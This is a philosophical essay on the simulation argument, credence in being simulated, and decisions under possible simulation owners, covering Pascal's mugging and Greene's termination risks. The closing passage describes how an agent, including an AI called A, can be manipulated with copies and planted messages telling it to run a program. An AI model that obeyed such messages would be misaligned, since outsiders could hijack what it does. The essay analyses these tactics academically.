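Thomas gives an example in which the people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, the people in each of those create 100 more, and the process stops there. He points out that 99% of the worlds then contain no simulations. If every world has the same number of people, we can also calculate how a discovery would change someone's odds of being simulated.

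| Kind of world | How many there are |
|---|---|
| Base reality | 1 |
| Simulated worlds that run simulations | 100 |
| Simulated worlds that run none | 10,000 |

Someone who knows about this arrangement, but not whether her own world runs simulations, should put the odds that she is simulated at 10,100 to 1. If she then finds 100 simulations running in her world, she can rule out being in one of the 10,000 worlds that run none, and the odds fall to 100 to 1. The discovery is therefore evidence that she is in base reality. She should still be almost certain that she is simulated, but only because of what she already knew about the arrangement.

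In practice nobody knows the arrangement, so the update depends on how much more likely such a discovery is in a simulated world than in base reality. Suppose the odds of being simulated start even, and that a civilisation in base reality has a 1% chance of running such simulations at our stage of history. The chance that a simulated civilisation runs them depends on what its owner allows.

| What owners do | Chance of finding simulations in a simulated world | Credence in being simulated, after finding some |
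|---|---|---|
| Let history take its course | 1% | 50% |
| Usually prevent simulations within simulations, to save computing power | 0.01% | about 1% |
| Prefer to simulate the period when simulations begin | 10% | about 91% |

We cannot use the price of computing in our world to work out which row is correct. We would have to know something about the owners' aims.

In his 2021 working paper, Thomas only urged caution about assuming that such a discovery would raise the odds that we are simulated. By 2024 he claimed to refute the view that it must, and the first two rows show that he is right. But the discovery would raise the odds, as Bostrom and Greene hold, if we had independent reason to think that owners were fascinated by the dawn of simulation.

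Thomas mentions one exception in a footnote. If the newly discovered simulations contain exact copies of you, then you might be in one of them, and you are in Dr. Evil's position. Whether the exception applies depends on what the simulations contain, and a laboratory could run a quadrillion of them without including a copy of you.

### An argument that does without a high ratio

Thomas still thinks we are much more likely to be simulated than not. He agrees with critics that we have little evidence for step 3, but his own argument requires only a small chance that step 3 is true.

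Thomas begins by supposing that he is in base reality. What he knows about computers is then knowledge about base reality, and it suggests that his descendants could run enormous numbers of simulations of the 21st century, perhaps on a whim. In his example, there is a 90% chance that they run none and a 10% chance that they produce 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated must be at least equal to this ratio.

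To see why, we can give a weight of 1 to the possibility that he is in base reality and the simulations happen. The possibility that he is in base reality and they never happen then has a weight of 9. If they do happen, there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, so the possibility that he is simulated has a weight of 100. The odds that he is simulated are therefore 100 to 10, a credence of about 91%, even though he started with only a 10% chance that anybody would run the simulations.

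The surprising result comes from applying the 10% *after* supposing that he is in base reality. Suppose someone instead starts with a 10% credence that the simulations happen, without supposing anything about where she is. She divides that 10% among the people who would exist if they did, so her credence that she is simulated is 100/101 of 10%, or about 9.9%. If she learned that she was in base reality, she would have strong evidence that the simulations never happen, because almost everyone would be simulated if they did. Her credence in them would fall from 10% to about 0.1%, and the expected ratio would be 0.11 instead of 10. Thomas's theorem still holds for her, but it no longer implies that she is probably simulated.

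This is the same dispute between thirding and double halfing that determined whether the boxed AI's keeper should fear a claim about a million copies. A thirder, who favours possible worlds with more people in her position, can accept both the 10% and the 91%, but a double halfer can't. Thomas's principle about frequencies can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept the principle and it governs only how an agent divides her credence within a given world.

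If the thirder is right, it matters a great deal how easily simulations can be run. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants run the simulations, but that they would create a trillion simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is then a million to one. The thirder becomes nearly certain of being simulated because the huge number of simulated people outweighs the tiny probability, much as in the stranger's speech about 3^^^^3 people. Anyone who distrusts such reasoning from a stranger has some reason to distrust it here, although an estimate of what computers can do is better evidence than a stranger's word.

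Thomas gives the expected number of simulations great influence over the odds that he is simulated, but denies that finding a laboratory full of them must raise those odds. The two claims are consistent because he compares himself only with people who share his relevant evidence. Before the discovery, those are people living on something like 21st-century Earth. Afterwards, they are only those who also seem to have such a laboratory, and our descendants might simulate very few of them.

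### Whether your own experiences count

The link between steps 3 and 4 is Bostrom's rule that our credence in being simulated should equal the fraction of people like us who are. Weatherson attacked this rule in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), two years before his reply to Elga. He was willing to grant every step but the last, including that simulated people will eventually far outnumber humans.

Weatherson argues against the general principle behind the rule. He imagines a perfectly rational person called Rat, who has stubbed her toe and spent the evening in a rocking chair, drinking beer, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about Bostrom. She is fairly sure nobody else has had an evening quite like it. He defines a "suman" as either a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who hasn't. Hardly anyone has had such an evening, so nearly all simulated people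 are sumans and nearly all sumans are simulated.

If more than 90% of people are simulated, more than 85% are sumans. If Rat applies the principle to both properties, her credence that she is both simulated and a suman must be more than 75%. No one who is both has had the evening, so her credence that she had it must be below 25%, even though she plainly remembers it.

Nobody thinks Rat should doubt her sore toe. The natural reply is that her evening is evidence about whether she is a suman, but not about whether she is simulated. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people are simulated, and that ten people have had such an evening, nine of them simulated and one human. Then 892 of the 1,000 are sumans (the 891 simulated people who had no such evening and the one human who did), but only one of the ten is. Learning about the evening should therefore reduce Rat's credence that she is a suman from about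 89% to 10%, and leave her credence that she is simulated at 90%.

The count depends on the assumption that such evenings are equally common in both groups, which Weatherson challenges. We have no reason to think Rat's experiences are likelier for a human than for a simulated person, but he denies that this gives us a reason to think they are equally likely. He also thinks Rat's evidence may include more than her experiences. If it includes the fact that light is striking her eyes, she is human, because a simulated person has only simulated eyes. Weatherson concludes that even if Rat knows that most people like her are simulated, she may rationally be very confident that she is human, though he doesn't claim that she has to be.

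Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle, had no sound argument against the correct version, and had not addressed the original arguments for it. In one of those arguments, Bostrom points out that if we knew everybody with experiences like ours was simulated, we could deduce that we were too. He finds it plausible that as the simulated fraction rises through 90%, 99% and 99.9%, our credence that we are simulated should also gradually approach 1. That is plausible, but it doesn't require our credence to *equal* the fraction. Our credence could be only 20% when the fraction was 90% and still gradually approach 1 as the fraction did.

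An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Thomas reports, weakens the example of the eyes. Chalmers has argued that a simulated person's word "eyes" refers to whatever people in her world see with, so she is right to say that she has eyes, and having them is no evidence either way. Thomas suggests an example that is harder to dismiss. We ordinarily claim to know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. A simulator could save trouble by simulating a small inhabited region and making the rest merely appear to exist. So if we know that the universe is vast, we have evidence that it is not a simulation.

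Bostrom answered in 2005 that in a world where most people are simulated, illusions are so common that nobody can take such appearances at face value. Thomas can't simply use this answer, because he does not assume that most people are simulated. He argues instead that the general appearance of our world already makes it likely that we are simulated, and that this may prevent us from knowing that the universe is as large as it looks. He admits that he has no compelling argument for this, but calls the position defensible.

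Bostrom seems to have the better case on this point. Rat would have the same memories of the evening whether or not someone was simulating her, and it is hard to see what could justify her having great confidence. But Bostrom's principle applies only once she knows the fraction, and that knowledge depends on evidence she gathered inside a world that may be a simulation.

### What our computers tell us about other worlds

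Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, objects that the simulation argument relies on some of our evidence and discards the rest. It assumes that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation, but none about anything that would settle whether we are simulated, such as whether we have two physically real hands. A simulator that could deceive us about our hands could also deceive us about computers, and Birch sees no justification for treating the two kinds of evidence differently.

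Someone in a simulated world can infer that the world outside has enough computing power to produce her experiences, but not much more. Computation might take far fewer resources in her world than in the outer one, or far more. Physicists in her world might discover a strict limit on computation that the outer world doesn't have. As Thomas says, if he is simulated, he has no experience of the ground level of reality, so he has little information about how many people live there or how many simulations they create.

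Bostrom has answered this worry with a dilemma. If we are simulated, then at least one simulation exists, and the third alternative is true. If we aren't, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the original argument shows that one of the three alternatives holds. This is a reasonable defence of the three-way conclusion, but it doesn't support step 4. The second half of the dilemma relies on the evidence about computing only by assuming that we are not simulated, so that evidence can't then show that we are.

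Ancestor simulations would be an exception. A civilisation that wanted an accurate record of its own past would give its simulated people the same physics, so their scientists would be right about the outer world without observing it. Our evidence about computing is therefore informative about the outer world if our simulators want to recreate their past, but it may be almost useless if they are making art or games, or testing alternative laws of physics. Bostrom's argument concentrates on ancestor simulations, which already involves an assumption about what simulators want.

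Another version of the argument compares possible worlds before we look at any evidence, so it does not depend on trusting our evidence about the outer world. Suppose there is one original 21st century and nine simulated ones, and exactly one person across all ten has your life, down to the scar on your knee. Nothing about the scar suggests that its owner is in the original history rather than, say, the third simulation. It therefore seems that you should give each of the ten possibilities the same credence, and be 90% confident that you are simulated *if* a world of this kind exists.

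This avoids Birch's charge, because it gives a reason to doubt your place in the world while keeping your other beliefs about the world. But it requires a view about which possible worlds deserve equal credence. That is easy when the worlds differ only in who has a scar, and much harder when the people of one world simulate their own past while those of another invent a species and a physics unlike their own. Elga's indifference principle doesn't cover such comparisons, since he confined it to people within a single world.

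### Weighing programs instead of counting people

The universal prior, which favours hypotheses with shorter programs, gives a rule for such comparisons. If we apply it to an agent's experiences, the program must generate a world and pick out the person in it who has those experiences. Having to pick out that person changes the effect of making copies.

Suppose a program of *L* bits generates a world in which one person has your experiences, and picks that person out. Its weight is 2⁻ᴸ. If the world instead contains 1,024 such people, the program needs about ten more bits to pick one out, so each has a weight of 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁰⁾. Together they have a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the same as the one person had, so the copies don't make the world more probable under this weighting. A thirder would make it 1,024 times as probable because of them.

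A simulated person may also be harder to pick out, because the program has to find the right computer in the outer world and then the right person in the computer's memory. If that takes 20 more bits than finding the same person in an unsimulated world, the hypothesis that she is simulated has about a millionth of the weight of the hypothesis that she is not. Nobody knows the real figure, and a simulator might try to reduce it by making its creations easy to find. Even so, the weight depends on how simply a program can describe a person, and cheaper computing does not shorten that description.

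This would largely end the brain race between Dr. Evil and the Philosophy Defense Force. Dr. Evil could fill his station with a million brains that had his experiences, and the Force could build a billion, without either changing the odds by much.

In *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), the physicist Markus Müller goes further and proposes that the fundamental question for physics is what you should expect to experience next, rather than what the world contains. On his view, you are your "self state", an abstract pattern of information that includes your memories. A brain or a computer may represent that pattern, but you are not located in either. What probably happens to you next is whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from the pattern alone. Müller means this as a law of nature, not just as advice about forming beliefs.

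Müller therefore doesn't accept that if most people are simulated, you probably are too. He thinks that the question of whether you are "really" in a simulation has no meaning as it stands, but that you can meaningfully ask whether you will soon have an experience that reveals one. For example, the Moon might vanish and a laughing face might take its place and announce that it created you. Induction from your past experiences predicts that the Moon will stay where it is, and Müller thinks you will probably see it stay there, however many computers contain your pattern.

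Müller imagines that you run a simulated world on your desk, with an inhabitant called Charlie. If the simulation is closed, meaning that nothing outside affects it once it has started, he says you can shut it down without killing her, because her pattern still exists as a mathematical object and the best prediction from it is still that her world continues. In his most developed mathematical model, the shutdown changes her expectations by an extremely small amount. He compares such a simulation to a film rather than a zoo, since destroying a film does nothing to its characters.

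The inhabitants of a closed world then have no reason to fear an owner's threat to switch it off. Müller's account of intervention also weakens threats of torture. Suppose you are simulating Charlie's world and place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. The figure on your screen is astonished, but Charlie's memories gave no inductive reason to expect a rabbit, so Charlie herself will probably go on living in a world without one. Müller calls the astonished figure a "changeling". She is conscious, remembers Charlie's life as her own and believes that she is Charlie. By the same reasoning, if an owner suddenly begins to torture Charlie for disobedience, a changeling will suffer most of the pain.

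This would reassure Charlie only if she were selfish, because the changeling would still suffer. It also wouldn't protect her from an owner with an established record of punishment. If everyone in her world who disobeyed had burst into flames, her memories would include that pattern, and by induction she should expect to burn too. So on Müller's view, a threat should be taken seriously because of a visible pattern of punishment, and the number of simulations and the cost of running them are irrelevant.

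Relying on this protection would be unwise. Müller presents his view as a framework that still lacks a satisfactory mathematical form. His existing model doesn't allow for forgetting, and he has yet to show that the approach reproduces distinctively quantum results. Outside observers also couldn't test the predictions that matter most here, because they would see the tortured figure insist that she was Charlie whether Müller was right or wrong. Someone who gave his view a credence of 10% should reduce her fear of the owner by at most a tenth.

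### How much a threatener gains from cheapness

Suppose that the thirders are right, that counting is the correct method, and that cheap computing makes it almost certain that we are simulated. Someone who started with Bostrom's credence of one third has almost tripled it. In the earlier example of an owner with a one-in-a-million chance of punishing a refusal, her credence in the punishment rises from one in three million to almost one in a million. It can't go above one in a million, however cheap simulations become, unless she also changes her mind about what owners want.

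Cheapness might also raise or lower that second figure. An owner who runs a trillion simulations can hardly watch them all, and may never learn what any one person does. But when simulations cost almost nothing, a few enthusiasts could run most of them. If 999,999 owners run one simulation each and a single cruel owner runs a million, about half of all simulated people belong to the cruel one. A kind owner who ran a million would have the same share. Without evidence about who the enthusiasts are, the agent can't tell whether cheapness makes her more or less likely to have a cruel owner.

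Greene makes perhaps the best attempt to derive an owner's demand solely from the computing power that simulations need. He argues that we should not run ancestor simulations, because our owner might shut our world down to save resources. If each world ran 1,000 simulations, there would be a billion worlds at the third level, and the computers in base reality would have to run them all. In an earlier paper that Thomas quotes, Jenkins suggests that this technology will become widespread around 2050, that owners will probably end their simulations at about that time, and that planning for anything later is futile.

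On Thomas's reading, part of Greene's case depends on the claim that starting simulations would be evidence that we are in one. Someone who follows evidential decision theory would then have a reason not to start any, since doing so would be bad news. If Thomas is right, starting simulations may not be evidence that we are simulated. In his example with 100 simulations at each level, someone who found that her world was running simulations became less confident that she was simulated. She would still have a causal reason not to start simulations, since an owner might notice and object.

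Harris used Greene's warning to argue that advanced civilisations have reason not to create simulations, and therefore don't. Bostrom answers in *The Simulation Argument* that nearly all of them would have to abstain for this argument to work. Even a tiny fraction who valued simulations more than their own safety could create most of the people like us. But owners who ran simulations despite the danger to themselves might not shut down a world for using too much computing power.

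## What an owner with unpredictable wishes gives you reason to do

If someone thinks her world may have an owner, the prospect of reward or punishment from that owner gives her a reason to choose an act only if she thinks the owner is more likely to reward that act than the alternative, or less likely to punish it.

Suppose she is deciding whether to comply with a demand. Let *d* be the amount by which complying would reduce the chance that an owner punishes her, after allowing for her doubt that there is an owner. Let *L* be the harm the punishment would do. Complying then reduces her expected harm by *dL*, and she should comply if this is more than what she would lose by complying. Rewards work the same way, with *d* as the increase in the chance of a reward and *L* as the size of the benefit.

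For example, suppose that her credence in an owner is one third, that complying would make her 1 unit worse off, and that the punishment would make her ten million units worse off. If an owner would punish her with probability two in a million whatever she did, her expected loss from punishment is about 6.7 units. That is more than she would lose by complying, but complying wouldn't reduce it, so she should refuse. If complying would halve the chance that an owner would punish her, *d* is one in three million and *dL* is about 3.3 units, so she should comply. If complying would double that chance, she should refuse even if complying had no other downside.

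Certainty that her world had an owner would triple the 3.3, but a difference of zero would still be zero.

### Opposite demands

Pascal's Wager argues that a chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies any finite sacrifice. Philosophers have long answered that other possible gods could make opposite demands. As *Pascal's Mugging* puts it, there is an Allah for every Christ and a Zeus for every Allah, and even a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. One commenter applied the same idea to simulations. For all he knew, typing QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering in the world outside, but he saw no reason to avoid typing it because it seemed just as likely to prevent the suffering.

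Yudkowsky thought the infinite rewards of the original wager were easy to cancel because infinities are all the same size. Finite stakes have to balance exactly, because even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, will outweigh everything else. Under the universal prior, a one-bit difference in program length is enough to upset the balance. If an owner who kills people when someone types those letters has a program one bit shorter than that of an owner who kills them when nobody does, the first owner is twice as probable.

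A rough balance is enough when the stakes are smaller. If the punishment is a million times as bad as complying, the agent can ignore the demand as long as *d* is below one in a million.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends the cancelling argument in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal first assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so no single promise is worth his wallet. The mugger answers that whenever he promises *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal's expected reward then grows without limit as *x* increases, even after he divides it by a huge number to reflect his doubts about the colleagues. He could make his probabilities fall exponentially instead, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet,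 and the mugger could always invent more colleagues.

A stranger then comes out of the shadows and asks how Pascal knows that these colleagues are on the mugger's side. One of them might give him the same bliss for refusing to pay. As far as Pascal can tell, for every far-fetched way that paying might bring a reward, there is an equally probable way that refusing might bring the same reward. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention only to the rewards for paying. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the many gods of the older debate.

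They don't think all small risks cancel. When Pascal drives his car, the emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so he has some reason not to drive. If he is afraid that the mugger will knock him out, he should step back. The chance of a blow at any instant may be minute, but stepping back reduces it for every instant.

The response is weak because it requires the rewards for refusing to equal the rewards for paying. Hiller and Hasan concede that if the totals differed, perhaps Pascal should pay, but they argue that he has no reason to expect more from one than from the other. Weatherson's objection to Elga applies here too, because having no reason to think one quantity is larger is not a reason to think they are equal. Suppose Pascal can say only that paying changes his chance of a reward by somewhere between −10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁷. If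 the reward is 10¹⁸ days of bliss, the expected value of paying lies between a loss of ten days and a gain of ten days. Pascal is then permitted to keep his wallet, but he hasn't shown that keeping it is better than paying.

The mugger's promise also seems to favour paying over refusing. Hiller and Hasan reply, like one of Yudkowsky's commenters, that asking for a wallet is evidence against having such powers. That may well be true, but Pascal also needs to know what the mugger would do if he did have them. Suppose that hearing the promise reduces Pascal's credence in the powers from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷, and that 60% of powerful muggers who made this promise would keep it, while the other 40% would reward him only if he refused. Paying still gives him a 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ higher chance of a reward than refusing. If the reward is 10¹⁸ days, that difference is worth two days, twice what the wallet is worth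 to him.

Pascal can easily imagine other beings who would reward a refusal, such as one who admires people who resist fraud. But to show that they restore the balance, he would have to estimate their probability to within about 10⁻¹⁸, which nobody can do. The cancelling argument is therefore more convincing when nobody has stated a demand and the harm is not so large that a tiny imbalance decides the matter.

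### Hanson's advice

Even without hearing a threat, an agent could have a reason to favour one act if she could work out what owners tend to want. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), Hanson argued that we should base decisions on a weighted average over all the worlds we might be living in, so even a small chance of being simulated should have some influence. To guess what kinds of simulation our descendants will run, he looked at the kinds people make now and why. He expected some to be for historical research, but perhaps the vast majority to be for entertainment.

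His main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest from the future. The computer simulates the building and perhaps a few people visible from it. If the guest leaves to explore the city, it may erase the people at the party and replace them with people in the street. A simulated partygoer who knew this would discourage anyone from leaving and try to make sure everybody had a good time. She would also have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because she will never retire and Ethiopia is not part of the simulation.

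None of us knows anything so specific about our own world. But Hanson thinks we can still draw conclusions if the possible simulations, on average, shift our decisions in the same direction.

| What owners might tend to do | What Hanson advises |
|---|---|
| End simulations early | Live more for today |
| Simulate distant people crudely | Care less about effects on the rest of the world |
| Look for entertainment | Be dramatic |
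| Play the parts of famous people | Keep the famous people around you happy and interested in you |
| Study pivotal events | Take part in such events, and try to stop them from ending |
| Prefer worlds that resemble their own past | Make your world look likely to become rich |
| Reward and punish people on moral grounds | Live a life that they would praise |

The advice to live for today doesn't depend on what the owner thinks of you. It applies even if the owner is capricious, because a shutdown that nobody can predict or prevent still makes distant benefits less likely. Suppose an owner has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, whatever anyone does. A benefit due in 30 years then has a 74% chance of arriving. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that such an owner exists should value the benefit at about 91% of what it would otherwise be worth.

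The advice to care less about distant people also depends only on what the simulation contains. If an agent thinks there is a one-third chance that she is simulated, and that half of all simulated people live in simulations without a real Ethiopia, she should value a donation there at five sixths of its usual worth, which would seldom change where she gave.

Even this may be too large a reduction. Bostrom points out that most simulated people would live in single-person simulations only if these outnumbered ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one. For simulations of a hundred people, the ratio would be a billion to one. But small simulations need much less computing power, so such ratios are possible. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) expect simulations that centre on one person and need little computing power to be among the most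 common kinds.

The rest of Hanson's advice requires a guess about the owner's tastes, and the guesses conflict. His list of dramatic qualities includes violence as well as heroism, but a violent act that one owner enjoyed watching might be punished by a more moralistic owner. He also says that if owners end simulations when too many inhabitants believe they are simulated, you might want to keep others from learning that they are. But if many people in the owners' own history believed they were simulated, having too few believers in the simulation might be a problem. Hanson admits that future simulations will differ from today's in ways we don't anticipate, and offers his method only as a rough guide.

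### Two ways to provoke a shutdown

Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, also reasons from present practice, but he concentrates on research. He thinks that running ancestor simulations of our own, or experiments to test whether we are simulated, could lead an owner to end our world.

Ancestor simulations are dangerous because nested worlds put a load on the computers in base reality. If every simulated world could run as many simulations as the world above it, the program would never finish. Programmers today usually end a program that exhausts the computer's resources. An owner could instead alter our world so that our simulation computers didn't work or we no longer wanted to build them. But Greene argues that such changes would spoil a simulation designed to study history. Someone investigating the causes of the First World War would want to vary the initial conditions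 while keeping physics and human psychology the same.

Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will simulate millions of versions of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which Margaret decides to run it. Margaret has finished writing the program and doesn't know whether she is one of the simulated Margarets. Greene assigns running it a value of 1 if she is in base reality and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it has a value of 0 in both cases.

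All the Margarets have the same reasons, so she should expect them to choose alike. If she runs the program and there are a million simulated Margarets, her chance of being the original is about one in a million, and the expected value of running it is almost −1. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore not run it. Causal decision theory is harder to apply, because the more confident she is that she will refrain, the more confident she should be that there are no simulations and that she could safely run the program. Some decision theorists conclude that she has no stable answer under causal decision theory, though Greene thinks running the program is clearly irrational.

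Greene starts from Margaret's reasoning to argue that we should refrain from running ancestor simulations and believe that we live in base reality. But unlike us, Margaret knows that the simulations contain copies of her, which makes her an exception to Thomas's argument that running simulations needn't be evidence of being in one. She also knows exactly what her owner punishes, because the owner is another Margaret who wrote the same program.

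Greene compares testing whether we are simulated to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, you have only weak evidence that it is empty, and the shot that would prove it was loaded would also kill you. A physics experiment that found nothing unusual would likewise be only weak evidence that we aren't simulated, since a good simulation might look exactly like base reality. The experiment's value therefore depends on the "shocking" result that we are simulated.

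Let *s* be the chance of the shocking result, *K* the value of the knowledge, *t* the chance that the owner then ends our world, and *D* how bad that would be. If we ignore the small value of an ordinary result, Greene's reasoning gives an expected value of

*s* × (*K* − *tD*)

The experiment is worth doing only if *t* is less than *K*/*D*. If the end of the world is a trillion times as bad as the knowledge is good, *t* must be less than one in a trillion. This limit holds even if the experiment will almost certainly find nothing, because *s* multiplies the benefit and the danger equally.

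The value of *s* does affect how worried we should be. Greene suggests that scientists should not run an experiment unless the chance of it destroying us is exceedingly small, and says that even a 0.001% chance would be a serious objection to an experiment at a particle collider. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. If *s* is one in a billion and *t* is one in ten, the chance of destruction is one in ten billion, or 0.8 expected deaths. That chance might count as exceedingly small, but even one expected death is a serious harm to accept for a result that will probably be uninformative.

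An owner might also reward us for finding out. If *r* is the chance of a reward and *R* is its value, the expected value becomes

*s* × (*K* + *rR* − *tD*)

If the owner is as likely to send us to paradise as to destroy us, and paradise would be as good as destruction would be bad, the two possibilities cancel out and the knowledge gained from the experiment makes it worthwhile. Greene compares the hope of paradise to speculative theology and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has seriously defended such experiments by appealing to a possible reward. His argument for treating shutdown as more likely depends on what he infers about owners from human research.

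He denies that his argument resembles Pascal's Wager, because it uses finite harms and a specific hypothesis that we can assess on the evidence. He thinks the many-gods objection gets its force from infinite rewards. This is only partly right. Finite harms do prevent a single tiny possibility from automatically settling the decision. But a possible owner who would reward the experiment still counts against one who would punish it, so we have to know which is more likely.

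### Evidence or projection

Hanson and Greene use similar methods but reach different conclusions about who is likely to own a simulation. Hanson expects most simulations to be for entertainment. Greene thinks research simulations should be at least as likely, partly because a historian needs a huge number of runs, while someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one. If physicists proved that we were simulated, they might ruin the historian's data, but an audience might enjoy the twist. Greene accepts that entertainers might be more tolerant. So whether *d* is positive or negative for the same experiment may depend on whose assumptions we use.

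The owners may not resemble us. According to Turchin and colleagues, our world is more likely to belong to an alien civilisation than to our descendants. They suggest that aliens might simulate many possible civilisations to find out why they have not met any others. They also note that if we are simulated, our guesses about our owners' ethics become doubtful. Even so, they predict which simulations owners will end, and conclude that most of the likeliest kinds will end within a few hundred years.

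Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, reply to Greene that our owners may be simulated themselves. If there are simulated worlds at two levels and we are equally likely to be at either, the chance that our owners live in base reality is only 50%. The chance is much lower if we count worlds instead of levels. In Thomas's example with 100 simulations at each level, only about 1% of simulated worlds have owners in base reality. Owners who suspected that they were simulated would be very interested in what happens when a society finds out that it is simulated. They might even end the worlds that seemed unlikely to find out.

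In their other arguments, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham suppose that the owners care only about base reality. They doubt that discovering we are simulated would affect wars or climate policy much, since people would still have the same problems, and many already believe that someone created the world. If it did have large effects, the owners could still learn something from them. After a faulty experiment, scientists in base reality could wrongly conclude that they were simulated, and our reaction would show the owners what might happen next. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham conclude that we can't decide whether to test by appealing to precaution, because an owner might end our world for testing or might end it for not testing.

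This is the cancelling argument again, and it shows only that there are possibilities on both sides. Greene could accept all of them and still think that an owner is more likely to shut down a spoiled experiment than an incurious world. But he would have to show this, and his evidence is about programmers who have never encountered a conscious simulation.

Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) disputes a different assumption, that an owner would destroy our world if we discovered it was a simulation. An owner who would notice our discovery must be watching closely, and so could read about a planned experiment and fake its results. Owners who run millions of worlds would also have met such experiments before, and would presumably have found a better response than destroying every world that built a radio telescope. The post takes the danger of using too much computing power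 more seriously, since faking a result would not reduce the power used. One reader, who had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school, doubted that the owner would be watching at all. He imagined an owner who found out a day or two later that half the output had not been saved.

Turchin and colleagues think that undeniable glitches might lead to a shutdown but that philosophical speculation would not. They also describe an experiment that compared the rate of errors in computer memory above ground and in a shielded bunker. If radiation in the owner's world had been causing the errors, moving the computer should have made no difference. The rate fell in the bunker, so the errors appear to come from our own world, which is a boring result in Greene's terms.

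Reasoning from human motives has some value, but how much depends on how likely the owner is to share them. Suppose an agent has a credence of one third that her world has an owner and, if it does, one tenth that the owner has the tastes Hanson describes. With such an owner, suppose being more interesting would reduce her chance of deletion by one in a thousand. If other owners don't care how interesting she is, *d* is one in 30,000. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years should give up about half a day of life for that reduction in risk. But if being interesting would raise her chance of deletion under those other owners by even one in 9,000, she should give up nothing.

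Our world's history is better evidence, because it can count against particular kinds of owner. For decades, people have openly discussed whether they are simulated, and the world still exists. Unless our memories of those decades are false, this is some evidence against an owner who ends a world as soon as its philosophers become suspicious. It is much weaker evidence against an owner who is waiting for a successful experiment.

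### Owners who ignore incentives

A policy of refusal can deter an owner who makes demands because she expects people to obey, but not a capricious owner, who doesn't choose her victims by what she expects to gain. Complying doesn't help either, because if obedience reliably reduced the danger, her behavior would be predictable in that respect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying a demand leaves an agent 10 points worse off and being punished leaves her 100 points worse off. An owner who responds to incentives won't punish her if she is known to refuse demands, but an owner committed to punishing refusal will. A capricious owner makes the demand and then punishes her 30% of the time, whether or not she obeyed.

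| Owner | Expected cost of a policy of complying | Expected cost of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to incentives | 10 | 0 |
| Committed punisher | 10 | 100 |
| Capricious | 40 | 30 |

A capricious owner is just as likely to punish the agent whether it obeys or refuses, so refusing is better by 10, the amount the agent loses by obeying.

The agent will rarely know which kind of owner runs the simulation. Suppose an owner proves her power by rearranging the stars and then makes a demand. The agent is 99% confident that this owner is capricious and 1% confident that she is a committed punisher. Obeying then reduces the chance of punishment by one percentage point, so the agent should obey if the punishment is more than 100 times as bad as obeying. If the agent were 99.99% confident that the owner was capricious, the punishment would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad.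 The possibility that an owner is capricious makes *d* smaller, but *d* can't reach zero unless the agent is certain that the owner is capricious.

The agent would need an equal credence in a contrary owner, who punishes people for obeying and spares those who refuse, to cancel the remaining 1%. Although such an owner is easy to imagine, she would need a reason to think the two owners equally likely, because a stated demand seems more likely to come from someone who wants obedience than from someone who wants the opposite.

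A record of past punishments would help the agent more than further thought about what owners might want. If a committed punisher always carries out threats and never harms anyone who obeys, one unpunished refusal would show that the owner is not one. If the owner had punished six of 20 people who refused and six of 20 who obeyed, the agent would have good evidence that obedience made little difference. Nobody has such a record for our world, and no one has shown that any misfortune here was an owner's punishment.

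## How an agent that updates can be exploited

An agent can estimate how likely each possible owner is to be running her, even if she can't tell what owners want. Owners who know how she makes this estimate can try to change the result.

### Buying credence with copies

Suppose several parties run copies of an agent, all with experiences that match hers, and party *i* runs *nᵢ* of them. If she divides her credence evenly among everyone she might be, her credence that party *i* is running her is

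*nᵢ* / (1 + the total number of copies)

The 1 is for the original. If ten parties run a million copies each, each party's share is about 10%, and her credence that she is the original is about one in ten million. If one party then doubles its number, its share rises to about 18% and each of the others falls to about 9%.

That extra share can decide what she does. Suppose five parties punish copies who turn left, five punish copies who turn right, and all the punishments are equally bad. While each party has an equal share of her credence, a selfish agent has no reason to prefer either direction. If one party that punishes turning left then doubles its number of copies, the five parties that punish turning left together have about 55% of her credence, and she should turn right.

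The other parties can respond by doubling their own number of copies. When all ten have done so, each again has 10% of her credence but spends twice as much on copies. A party that wants half her credence while the other nine stay at a million copies each needs about nine million.

All this assumes that she knows the copies exist. If a party only claims to have made them, its gain depends, as before, on whether she is a thirder or a double halfer.

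### Starting the simulation yourself

An agent can also be led to create the copies itself. Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions* describes an AI called A, which does each task by predicting what its user would do and doing the same. A human decides instead in one case in a hundred.

A receives a message telling it to run a program P, which would create *N* copies of A in exactly its present state. Whenever a copy tried to consult a human, another program would answer instead, and if the copy asked about this message, that program would tell it to run P. The message adds that someone may already have attacked the computer in this way, in which case A could be one of the copies.

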